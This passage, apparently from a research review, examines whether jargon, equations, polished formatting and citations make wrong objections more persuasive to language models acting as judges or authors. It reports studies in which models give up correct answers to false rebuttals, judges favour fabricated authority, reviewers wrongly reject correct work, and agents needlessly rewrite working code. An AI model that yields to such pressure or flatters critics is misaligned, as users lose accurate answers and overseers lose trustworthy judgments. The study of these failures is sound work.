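"Jargon" can mean at least three things, one of which is precise technical terms. Suppose an author model answered the earlier counting question wrongly, with 33 + 20 = 53, and a reviewer model replied, "The two sets are not disjoint." Disjoint sets have no members in common, so the reply identifies the exact error. Without the term, the critique would be weaker or longer. But a precise term can also be used to give a false reason, as in "The two sets are disjoint, so nothing needs subtracting."

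Specialist words can also replace ordinary ones without adding meaning. In the jargon version of the objection to 47, "the cardinality of the intersection" just means "the 6".

Writing can sound formal or scientific without specialist words. "On review, the adjustment at the final stage is unsupported, and the result should be restated as 53" sounds like an auditor's report but gives no reason. Such a tone can mislead even experts for a while. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models wrote legal judgments for the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The judgments read well and looked formally correct, and even the jury at first took them to be legally valid, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions.

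Technical synonyms and tone are surface features of an objection, but precise terms are part of its content. An instruction to "make this more technical" can change all three, so an experiment has to show which of them its rewrites changed.

The suspicion that empty technical language persuades comes from research on people. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings, which made bad explanations more satisfying to readers without training in the field. This result does not show whether language models share the weakness.

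### A debate in which one side uses jargon

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of jargon so far. It examines a debate method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. The paper analyses verdicts from 369 people. Six language models also judged the debates, but only to help select the material.

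The researchers used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the evidence in the story but not invent any. The judges read only the debate, so they could not check the speeches against the story.

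Each story had one plain debate. To make a jargon version, the researchers regenerated one side's argument and rebuttal and left the other speeches unchanged. They instructed the debater to put legal, forensic or technical labels on ordinary evidence and to imply that the labels made its interpretation more rigorous, without adding evidence or changing its conclusion. In one example from the instructions, a discrepancy in a witness's account becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency". The jargon version therefore adds a professional tone and a hint of superior rigour as well as new vocabulary. Because the opponent's speeches stayed the same, nobody in the debate pointed out that the labels added nothing.

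Another rewrite, which the researchers called "verbosity", gave the debater a second reason with its own supporting facts, as well as more words. In their example, a speaker who has linked a suspect to a garden through muddy footprints also mentions a broken latch on the rear gate. A judge who finds the longer speech more convincing may be responding sensibly to the extra evidence. The other two rewrites made the debater keep returning to one opening fact (anchoring) or use a logical fallacy.

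A judge model scored each side of every debate for clarity, organization, evidence, argument, responsiveness and conduct, and both sides needed at least 27 points out of 30 for the debate to pass. Six models then judged the rewritten debates: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5.4. The researchers kept a rewrite only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away from it. Otherwise they generated another. Neither check compared the jargon version's meaning with the plain version's.

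This left 64 rewritten debates and 4 plain ones. Each participant read one debate and chose the guilty suspect, with a small bonus for a correct choice. The researchers measured the effect of a rewrite as

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{first speaker chosen} \mid \text{first speaker rewritten}) - P(\text{first speaker chosen} \mid \text{second speaker rewritten})\right],$$

with both probabilities estimated by logistic regression. The division by two turns the gap between the two conditions into an average gain for the rewritten side.

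| Rewrite | Readers | Shift towards the rewritten side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 75 | +7.2 pp | −3.9 to +17.8 |
| Second reason ("verbosity") | 72 | +11.1 pp | −0.8 to +22.3 |
| Anchoring | 74 | +9.2 pp | −2.4 to +20.4 |
| Logical fallacy | 76 | +7.1 pp | −3.9 to +18.0 |
| All four together | 297 | +8.6 pp | +2.9 to +14.2 |

Taken together, the rewrites shifted verdicts towards the side that used them, and the effect was statistically significant (p = .002). For jargon alone, the result is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly 18 points. The second reason came closer to significance (p = .052), but not after Liu and colleagues corrected for testing four rewrites. The four estimates are also too imprecise to rank. The paper is therefore evidence that persuasive rewriting sways people, but not that jargon does so on its own.

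The pooled average obscures a difference between the two speakers, because the regression assumes that rewriting has an equally strong effect for both. Readers chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time in the plain debates, 66.9% when the first speaker's side had been rewritten, and 49.7% when the second speaker's side had. Rewriting therefore gained the first speaker nothing and the second speaker about 21 points. Only 72 people read a plain debate, though, so some of this difference may be chance.

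### Did the wrong side gain more than the right side?

Liu and colleagues don't report whether rewriting swayed their human readers more when the accusation was false or when it was true, but their totals allow an estimate. Of the 297 people who read a rewritten debate, 174 chose the rewritten side and 153 chose the real culprit. The true accusation was rewritten in half of these debates and the false one in the other half, and readers were spread almost evenly across the debates. So about 60% of readers were right when the true accusation had been rewritten and about 43% when the false one had, compared with 51% in the plain debates.

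So the rewrites added roughly 9 points for the true side and 8 for the false side. In the terms used for author models, both rates rose and discrimination stayed about the same. The estimate is rough because few people read a plain debate. It also pools all four rewrites, so jargon on its own could still favour one side.

For the six models, the published verdicts do allow a count for each rewrite.

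| Rewrite | Right verdicts that turned wrong when the wrong side was rewritten | Wrong verdicts that turned right when the right side was rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 14 of 26 (54%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |
| Second reason | 12 of 26 (46%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |

Jargon seems to have helped the false accusation more, while a second reason helped the true one more, but the counts are too small and too selective to support that conclusion. Five of the 14 harmful changes come from a single debate, about a stolen school trophy, in which the jargon led all five models that had been right to change their answers. Without that debate, the wrong side's figure is 9 of 21, or 43%, almost the same as the right side's.

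The selection rule also guarantees some of the changes. Each cell of the table covers eight debates, and a debate was kept only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side, so each cell had to show at least eight changes even if jargon had no effect on average. When jargon was added to the right side, there were nine changes, one more than this minimum. The published table gives one verdict per model for each debate, so a model nearly evenly split between two suspects could have changed its verdict by chance, and the rule would have kept that debate as a success.

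GPT-5.4 was the only one of the six models to name the culprit in all four plain debates, yet it switched to the innocent suspect in five of the eight debates that gave the wrong side jargon. This shows that a capable model can switch in this way, but not how often it would with unfiltered jargon, because the jargon in these debates had been filtered for success.

The same selection affects the human results, since people read only rewrites that had already swayed at least one model. An average jargon-filled speech may be less persuasive than these rewrites. The researchers had planned to compare human and model judges but left that comparison out of the final analysis.

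*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which used models as judges of legal disputes, gives some idea of what adding a second reason does by itself. The number of arguments an advocate made had a small but significant effect on 12 of 20 judge models. More arguments usually helped, including with all four Qwen models, but Gemini 3 Pro and a low-reasoning version of GPT-5.1 favoured the advocate who made fewer. This partly matches *Who Flips?*, where longer wrong arguments swayed the two small Qwen models more and GPT-5.1 slightly less. Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from additional arguments, whose effect differs between models.

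### Do people notice it, and does hard vocabulary explain persuasion?

Readers in the debate study hardly noticed the jargon. Of the 75 people who read a jargon debate, 49.3% reported some biased style of arguing after giving their verdicts, nearly the same share as among readers of plain debates (48.6%). Only 6 correctly identified both the side and the technique. Across all four rewrites, people who identified the rewritten side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%). Noticing the bias may protect people, but the researchers asked about it after the verdict, and people may be readier to call a side biased once they have voted against it.

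Language models that persuade people tend to use harder words than human persuaders, but this doesn't show that the words make them more persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while chatting with a partner who argued for the right or the wrong answer. The partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 or a person who earned money for succeeding. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers followed Claude 45.7% of the time and human persuaders 35.4%.

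Claude used an average of 17.6 difficult words per chat, compared with 2.4 for the human persuaders. Much of that gap is due to length, because Claude wrote about 70 words per chat and people wrote 14. Difficult words made up 26% of Claude's text and 18% of the human text. DeepSeek had the highest share, at 28%, but it was not significantly more persuasive than people overall on the questions common to both experiments. It did have an advantage when arguing for wrong answers.

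The researchers tested which features of the text might account for Claude's advantage. Word count seemed to explain part of it when tested alone, but was no longer significant once they included other features. Words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", remained significant. They conclude that linguistic complexity alone does not fully account for the models' success. But the analysis included only the number of words, not their difficulty, so it provides little direct evidence about jargon. The result for certainty may not carry over to models, since confident words were more common in the failed arguments in *Who Flips?*. All of these results are correlations between wording and success, and none comes from changing the words while keeping the argument fixed.

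### An earlier test on models, with technical rewriting

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested changes in wording in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* and found that a technical style made text little more convincing. They used models from 2023 (GPT-4, Claude Instant v1, and the open models LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna and WizardLM), so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

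The study collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and web pages that argued for each answer. A model read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", then answered using only those two texts. Each paragraph was paired with at least five from the opposing side, and the model saw each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

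The researchers first looked for features associated with a high win rate. A standard readability score, based on word and sentence length, showed no relationship with win rate in any of the five models. Paragraphs that matched the question more closely had higher win rates in every model except GPT-4.

They then had Claude Instant edit the paragraphs that argued for "yes". For one edit, they asked it to use technical language without changing the content. Other edits made the text more confident, more objective or more detailed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the original. Compared with that control, the style edits tended to leave the win rate unchanged or lower it.

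Edits that tied the paragraph more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially. The simplest edit added a line at the start saying that the text was about the question, followed by the question. This adds no evidence, so its success suggests that the models were responding to relevance. Another edit added a sentence that made the paragraph's answer obvious, such as one saying that bottling water uses more water than the bottle holds. Its effect is harder to interpret because the sentence adds a claim, which changes the content as well as the relevance.

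Technical rewriting may have done badly for a related reason. Jargon replaces the everyday words in which people ask questions, so it can make a text look less relevant to a model that relies on matching words. Wan and colleagues measured the longest run of words that each edited paragraph shared with its question. The average was 1.97 words after the technical rewrite, the lowest of the ten edits, compared with 2.41 after an edit that only added a made-up author's name and phone number. The second figure is presumably close to that for the original text. If the model relied on matching words, the loss of everyday terms could have cancelled any authority the technical ones added.

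These results are consistent with the changed verdicts in the debate study. Wan and colleagues measured the average effect of a technical rewrite, whereas the debate researchers discarded rewrites that did not sway a model. Jargon could have no effect on average and still change the verdict in particular cases. The models are also about three years apart, and the tasks differ. An objection to an answer is nearly always about the question, whereas a paragraph from a website may stray from it, so a reviewer model has less to gain from sounding relevant. It could still lose something by avoiding the terms the author model used in its working.

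The experiment is also limited as evidence about false claims, because many of its questions have no agreed answer. On those questions, a high win rate doesn't show that the model made mistakes, as giving up a correct sum would. The experiment measures which texts a model followed, but not whether style made it worse at telling true claims from false ones.

### Judging a debate and defending an answer

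Experiments that present objections to an author model usually vary something other than vocabulary. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses four kinds of rebuttal: a bare contradiction, the same contradiction from a self-declared expert, one with a justification, and one with an invented article. It measures both harmful and helpful changes of answer, so its design would suit a test of jargon. But the four rebuttals differ in what they claim, and a claim of expertise doesn't require technical vocabulary. Kim and Khashabi compared formal with casual rebuttals, but the instructions changed along with the tone.

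The results from judges are a poor substitute for such a test, because judges and author models have different information. A judge in the detective debates has no answer of its own and cannot check the story. It has to rely on what the two speakers say, so it is naturally influenced to some extent by how they say it. An author model has the question, its own answer and often its working. On the counting problem, it could ignore the reviewer's vocabulary and recheck the count. This suggests that jargon should matter less to an author model, at least where it can check the claim.

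Other differences point the opposite way. The debate judge receives a reply from the other side, even if that reply ignores the jargon, while an author model usually receives only the objection. Models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment also accepted wrong arguments more often in conversation than as judges. Jargon could therefore have a small effect on judges and a larger effect, or none, on author models.

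The effect of jargon may also depend on how well the author model understands the terms. A model that can translate "the cardinality of the intersection" into "the numbers counted twice" can check a false claim as easily in either wording. Jargon is probably more misleading in a specialist field where the model is familiar enough with the vocabulary to be swayed by it but can't work out whether the claim is true.

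## Do equations, code snippets and tidy layout lend force to a wrong objection?

An equation or a piece of code states the reviewer model's objection exactly, so an author model can test it in a way that it can't test vague jargon. In the counting example, the objection used the equation |A ∪ B| = |A| + |B|. Up to 15 there are five multiples of 3 and three multiples of 5, so the equation gives eight numbers, but listing them (3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15) gives only seven. Putting a false claim into symbols can therefore make it easier to catch, but it can also make it harder if the author model takes the notation as a sign that somebody has already checked the claim.

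The code snippet that printed 53 carries the same risk. An author model that runs it will get the number the reviewer gave and may treat that as confirmation of the objection, although the run only confirms that 33 + 20 is 53, which nobody disputed.

Headings, numbered steps and boxed answers add no claims to an argument. They may make it look more careful than it is, but they can also make it easier to follow and therefore to check.

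### A meaningless equation in a research abstract

The suspicion that equations impress readers who don't check them comes from research on people. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to read two abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. He added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, stating that the researchers had developed a mathematical model of "sequential effects", followed by an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

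The table shows how many points higher people rated the abstract with the equation. The intervals are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Mean gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
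| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Eriksson found no effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, but the medicine group had only 16 people, too few to rule out a gain as large as the one in the humanities. Experience of reading research didn't seem to protect people, since the equation swayed those who had read over 100 reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

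The added sentence also changed the content, because readers learned from it that the researchers had built a mathematical model. Some may have given credit for the extra work and ignored the symbols. A version that mentioned the model without the equation would have separated the effect of the extra work from the effect of the symbols.

Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training can't evaluate the equation critically, but he did not test this explanation. If it also holds for language models, equations should have little effect on a model that can do the mathematics and more on one that can't.

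### Polished wrong solutions and plain right ones

A test on judge models gives some support to the first half of that prediction. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, studied seven biases in Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. Four of the biases, taken from earlier work, are preferences for the answer listed first, the longer answer, the answer a majority is said to favour, and positive wording. The researchers added tests for professional formatting, fabricated authority and a confident tone, each with 500 pairs of answers.

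The formatting test used right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Another model rewrote the wrong ones with step headings, a boxed answer and equations typeset in LaTeX, while the right ones appeared as plain text. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the question is how many fruits he has. The plain solution correctly gives 490. The polished one counts only the 90 extra pears and gives a boxed answer of 290.

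The authority test used questions about common misconceptions. The researchers added invented citations and scholarly language only to the wrong answers. The table shows how often each judge chose the wrong answer with an ordinary prompt and with each of two attempted remedies. In the first, the prompt warned the judge about the bias. In the second, which the researchers call self-debiasing, the judge gave a verdict, checked it for signs of the bias, and decided again.

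| Judge model | Formatting: ordinary / warned / self-debiased | Authority: ordinary / warned / self-debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 / 3.2 / 1.6% | 21.2 / 9.4 / 15.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 / 5.4 / 2.8% | 28.8 / 17.2 / 17.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8.8 / 9.2 / 4.4% | 49.0 / 25.2 / 34.4% |

Polished formatting did little damage here. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong solution in 12 of 500 pairs, and some of those may have been ordinary arithmetic mistakes. The researchers did not test pairs with both solutions in plain text, so the error rates are upper limits on the harm from formatting.

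Fabricated authority went with far more errors than LaTeX did, but differences between the two tests may explain some of the gap. A judge can calculate the number of George's pears, but it has to recall the truth about a popular misconception. The tests also treated right answers differently. Yin and colleagues had a model weaken right answers as well as embellish wrong ones, and in one authority example the right answer ends with "not totally sure though". A judge that rejects this answer may be reacting to the hedge as well as to the citation in the wrong answer.

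Self-debiasing removed between a third and a half of the formatting errors (4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, 10 of 24 for gpt-oss-120b and 22 of 44 for Gemma) and between a quarter and two fifths of the authority errors. A warning in advance worked better against fabricated authority, but slightly increased the formatting errors in all three models. For Claude, the small gain on formatting seems to depend on being told which bias to look for. When the researchers asked it to look for "any systematic bias", it made 13 formatting errors, one more than with the ordinary prompt.

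The polished answer was always the wrong one, so a judge that always chose the plainer answer would have scored 100%. If a remedy reduced errors, that could therefore mean the judge had become less swayed by formatting, or only that it had started to penalize it. Adding pairs in which the right answer was the polished one would have distinguished the two.

The judges also saw a complete correct solution beside the wrong one, and the problems were easy for models of this strength. An author model may lack both advantages, so the results are weak evidence of how convincing an equation makes a wrong objection in a field where the model can't do the calculation.

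### A formula in a model's review

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) comes closer to the situation of an author model, because its reviews led to real revisions. The author model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Each reviewer model then read the same 100 problems and solutions, without the reference answers, and either accepted each solution or rejected it with a critique. The author model revised each rejected solution once.

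| Reviewer | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions rejected | Final right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The author model itself | 18 of 52 | 41 of 48 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 of 52 | 27 of 48 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 52 | 2 of 48 | 52 |

Review by gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different family, raised the number of right answers from 52 to 64 without turning any right answer wrong (p = 0.0005). When the author model reviewed itself, it caught more errors but also rejected 35% of its own right answers, and the gain of six right answers was not statistically significant.

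The author model changed its answer after only 3 of those 18 false rejections, and all three new answers were wrong. When the same reviewer rejected a wrong answer, the author model changed it in 32 of 41 cases, though only nine of the new answers were right. It may have changed wrong answers more often because it rechecked its working, or because its confidence was higher on problems it had solved correctly.

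Tanveer describes a transcript in which a reviewer based a rejection on a formula. The problem was to find the maximum number of bishops that fit on an 8 × 8 chessboard with at most three on any diagonal. The reviewer stated, without justification, that the maximum for k bishops per diagonal on an n × n board is 2(n − 1)k. With n = 8 and k = 3 this gives 42, but the reference answer is 38.

A short count shows that 42 is impossible. The 15 diagonals running in one direction have lengths from 1 up to 8 and back down to 1. The two shortest at each end hold at most 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 bishops, and the other 11 hold at most three each, so the board can't hold more than 39. The formula is correct for one bishop per diagonal, where it gives 14, and the reviewer may have multiplied that familiar result by three. Because the claim of 42 is so specific, an author model could refute it with a little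 work.

The case shows that reviewer models do put false formulas into their critiques, but not that the formula was persuasive, because the paper doesn't report whether the author model adopted 42. Even if the model did adopt it, we couldn't tell whether the formula was responsible. The same reviewer might have changed the answer by writing only "the maximum is 42", or by rejecting the solution without giving a reason. The author model might also have changed its answer on a second attempt with no critique.

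In another transcript, the author model did accept the wrong objection, but the quoted objection is in words. It disputed a correct count of 17 circles by appealing to the nine-point circle theorem, by which nine particular points of any triangle lie on one circle. The author model then changed its count to 7. The appeal to the theorem is again part of the reviewer's reasoning, not just decoration. Tanveer chose the examples for their clarity, so they also don't show how common such critiques are.

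### False findings about code

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often judge correct code to be failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make them more critical. False findings also appear in real projects. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) classified developers' responses to review comments written by AI agents. In one case, an agent warned that a change had removed required setup steps and would break the build. The steps had never existed, and the developer dismissed the comment, but a model that had written the code might have accepted it.

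Coding agents often start editing after a complaint with no formal trappings. Bui, who works at Google, tested agents with simulated users who complained about working code without naming a failing case. On one set of tasks, four Gemini models edited their files after 56% to 80% of these complaints. But the two models with published figures on breakage for those tasks broke a working requirement in only 5.0% and 7.9% of cases.

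A test of code snippets would need to measure both whether the agent gives in and whether the program is damaged, because an agent can give in to a false finding without damaging the program. Somebody still has to review the edits, and each may introduce a fault. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that agents keep modifying sound code when a user repeats a request, and that GPT-5.4 removed up to 13 of its own earlier additions per codebase.

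Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, tested more detailed false findings. They gave five models 538 short Python programs, each containing a bug, along with a reviewer's diagnosis. One version of the diagnosis identified the real cause, while the other confidently blamed a different part of the program, naming a real variable, loop or function. The pass rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

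| Author model | Fixed after a correct diagnosis | Fixed after a wrong diagnosis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% | −11.0 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% | −30.1 pp |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% | −15.6 pp |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% | −30.5 pp |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% | −24.3 pp |

The researchers separately asked the models whether the wrong diagnoses identified the real cause, and the models mostly said no. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the models recognise bad instructions and follow them anyway. The table alone can't establish that, because a correct diagnosis tells the model where the bug is, and some of the difference comes from that help. A model given a wrong diagnosis could reject it and still fail to find the bug.

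A third condition, in which the models got no diagnosis, is a better comparison. The three open models (Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none, which suggests that the wrong diagnosis misled them.

The researchers then took the programs that a wrong diagnosis had made worse and ran five more rounds on them. In each round they gave the models a new wrong diagnosis and a real failing test. The models were no more likely to recover in later rounds. This counts against the idea that checkable evidence will expose a false finding, although the test included only programs on which the model had already been misled.

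The experiment doesn't measure a flip rate, since every program was faulty from the start and the author model had no correct answer to abandon. It doesn't test code snippets either, because the instructions for writing the diagnoses forbade them. Form also varied with validity, since the correct diagnoses used phrases such as "I noticed" and "I think", while the wrong ones were written with complete certainty.

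### False statements inside the code

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) put false statements into short programs and asked 17 models to predict the output. Comments that contradicted the code lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on average. Putting such messages in print statements, which run but don't affect the calculation, lowered it by 13.3 points. So the false messages did about as much harm in working code as in comments.

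Also, adding irrelevant code, such as branches that never run, lowered accuracy by 6.5 points even without any false message. A snippet in a critique might therefore mislead a model just by giving it more to read, though these programs were much more cluttered than a typical review.

The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and recent models may be much harder to mislead. In these runs, the models had to answer without working through the program step by step, and they did better when they were allowed to. They were also reading somebody else's program, so they had no answer of their own to defend.

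*Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) separates form from content more cleanly. The researchers placed explanatory comments written by a stronger model at the start of another model's program, which that model then continued. Comments describing a correct solution raised its success rate by 17.2% on average, on problems the stronger model had solved. The gain disappeared when the researchers made one step of each description wrong but kept its length, number of lines and tone, so the benefit depended on the comments' content. But the model was writing a new program, so this doesn't show how it would treat a false comment on a finished one.

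None of these experiments gave an author model its own correct work with the same false objection in plain and embellished versions. They therefore don't measure the effect of adding an equation or code snippet to the objection, setting it in LaTeX, or giving it Markdown headings and bullet points. These effects may be small in mathematics, where the models in *Who Flips?* gave up fewer right answers than in most other subjects and where a false equation is often easy to test.

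Invented test output may be more dangerous than any of these. "Input 15 fails: expected 8, got 7" looks like the kind of evidence that should make an author model reconsider. If the model can run the program, it can confirm that the output is 7, but it still has to work out whether 8 is the correct output.

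## Do citations and statistics, real or invented, lend force to a wrong objection?

Like invented test output, an invented citation looks like evidence, and an author model with no search tool cannot easily check it. A model that concedes to an objection because of a citation may therefore be reacting to the citation's appearance, or it may be treating the citation as a good reason to reconsider.

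### Four rebuttals, each containing the last

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions. After each answer, the researchers sent a rebuttal that argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. Some rebuttals continued the original conversation, while others, which the researchers call preemptive, stood alone in a new conversation.

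The rebuttals came in four strengths, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* later reused: a simple contradiction, a claim to expertise, a justification, and a citation with an abstract. Each version included everything in the one before, so the citation rebuttal was also the longest and contained the most argument.

Fanous and colleagues report that rebuttals with citations produced the most changes from right to wrong and the fewest from wrong to right, while simple rebuttals produced the most changes from wrong to right. If so, adding citations would make a model less able to tell right objections from wrong ones, because it would abandon more right answers and correct fewer wrong ones. That is worse than making the model more compliant, which would also lead it to correct more wrong answers.

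The published numbers support a weaker claim. The tables count changes by model, dataset and context, but not by type of rebuttal. For the four types, the paper gives only Z-scores, which measure how far a count is from what chance would produce. Citation rebuttals score +6.59 for changes from right to wrong and −6.59 for changes from wrong to right. These scores are equal and opposite, which suggests that the test covered only answers that changed, since the two kinds of change would then add up to 100%.

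The harmful share of answer changes can rise even when the number of harmful changes stays the same. Suppose simple rebuttals produce 100 corrections and 30 harmful changes, while rebuttals with citations produce 70 corrections and the same 30 harmful changes. The harmful share rises from 23% to 30%, although the model abandons no more right answers than it did with simple rebuttals.

The headline rates have a similar problem. The paper reports harmful changes in 14.66% of all exchanges, including those that began with a wrong answer, where no harmful change was possible. Excluding answers that went from wrong to right, which must have started out wrong, gives a minimum flip rate. For rebuttals within the conversation, that rate was at least 7.5% in algebra and 38.8% in medicine. *Don't Blame The Preferences* avoids the problem by dividing harmful changes by the number of exchanges that began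 with a right answer.

The association between citations and harmful changes was significant for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet but not for Gemini. It also held within the conversation (Z = 3.78), the case closest to an author model reading a critique. But the paper doesn't report a comparison of the fourth rebuttal with the third, which is needed to show what the citation added. The abstract would complicate even that comparison, because it describes what the supposed study found and so adds content as well as a name and a date.

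Adding persuasive material to a rebuttal didn't always make it more convincing. In 78.5% of the series of four rebuttals, the model's behaviour changed at most once between the simplest and the most elaborate. In the other 21.5% it went back and forth, so the model gave way to a simpler rebuttal but resisted a more elaborate one. Some of this may be random variation between replies.

The drop in corrections may come from how the researchers made the evidence. They had a small model, Llama 3 8B, write it without seeing the original question. When the author model was wrong, the rebuttal backed the right answer with an invented and possibly poor study. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also asks for fabricated support, whether the rebuttal is right or wrong. A model that ignores a correct rebuttal because its study looks dubious misses a correction, even though it was right to doubt the study.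 Neither design measures how a model responds to a sound critique with a genuine source.

### A citation can make a true claim less believable

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found signs of that kind of suspicion, although they interpret them differently. They took 110,282 true and false claims from datasets of general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They presented each claim both without a citation and with a real or fabricated one giving an author, a publication and a year. The models had not given their own answers first, so the experiment tests how a model assesses a claim, not whether it defends its own work.

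A reply counts as an error here if a judge model, Qwen3-8B, labelled it a hallucination. The judge was given the reply, the correct label for the claim and information about the source, and it output only true or false. Two annotators checked a sample of 1,500 replies, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.83.

The table shows error rates for true claims and whether a fabricated citation raised or lowered errors on false ones. For Llama, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, the published rise is up to 0.9 percentage points smaller than the difference between the first two columns, perhaps because its baseline comes from a larger sample.

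| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | Published rise | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.83% | 43.76% | 22.29 pp | fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.63% | 37.27% | 19.64 pp | fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.13% | 47.11% | 14.98 pp | fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.53% | 22.73% | 10.20 pp | rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.89% | 40.63% | 3.81 pp | rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.00% | 24.14% | 3.66 pp | rose |
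| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.04% | 16.28% | 3.23 pp | no clear change |

None of the seven models shows the pattern of errors that deference to authority would produce. A model that deferred to authority would accept cited claims more readily, whether or not they were true, so citations would reduce its errors on true claims and increase them on false ones. The results therefore don't fit Khurana and colleagues' description of the errors on true claims as models denying correct facts under "authority pressure".

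Three of them, Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku, show the reverse, with more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones. We would expect this if a citation made them more likely to reject any claim it came with. For Llama, errors rose by 22 percentage points on true claims and fell by 14 on false ones. In signal-detection terms, much of this is a shift of criterion towards rejection. The researchers suggest that the citation may trigger closer scrutiny in these models, a suggestion that fits poorly with their general account.

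In the two Gemma models and Phi-4, errors rose on both kinds of claim. The scoring might explain this, but neither deference nor distrust does. A reply can accept a true claim but describe the invented study as if it existed, or add false details about it. A judge told that the source is fabricated could reasonably call that a hallucination, and the label doesn't distinguish such replies from ones that deny the claim.

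Some of the error rates seem too high to consist only of denials. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate reached 77.39% on true claims of general knowledge with a fabricated citation. The model seems unlikely to reject three out of four simple facts from Wikipedia because of a made-up reference. More probably, some of the "errors" are replies that question the source or repeat it.

The researchers sorted publications into four tiers of prestige. Error rates didn't rise or fall consistently from one tier to the next in any model, and the largest spread across tiers was 3.68 percentage points. This also counts against authority as the explanation, because if models deferred to a source's standing, a famous journal should have had more effect than an obscure one.

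The other result is that citations from the wrong field, such as a medical journal cited for a point of law, usually caused more errors than citations from the right field. DeepSeek's error rate on legal claims was 6.99% with a legal citation and 35.69% with one from another field. A mismatched citation is weak evidence of authority, so the extra errors may come from suspicion or confusion.

Where the figures allow a comparison, whether a citation was real or fabricated also mattered less than whether there was one at all. Real citations raised GPT 5.4 mini's errors on true claims by 15.57 percentage points and fabricated ones by 19.64, while DeepSeek's errors rose by 2.77 and 3.23 points. The real citations didn't always fit the topic, though, because the researchers had no matching articles for general knowledge and borrowed references from the other three fields.

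The paper reports that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but its tables contradict this. Gemma 3 4B had an error rate of 24.14% on those claims and 42.24% on false claims with no citation. DeepSeek shows a smaller difference in the same direction.

If Llama, GPT and Claude are showing distrust, it would help an author model resist an invalid critique with an invented source, but it would also make the model ignore some sound critiques, including ones with genuine sources. Distrust fits the lack of corrections after citation rebuttals in *SycEval*, but not the association between those rebuttals and harmful changes. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the *SycEval* rebuttals included a justification and an abstract as well as a reference, and the models were older.

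### Invented studies against plain doubt

*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison for author models. Its "judge" is what this report calls a reviewer model. The researchers told the author model to assess each critique and revise only when warranted. In the main experiments, the same model played both author and reviewer.

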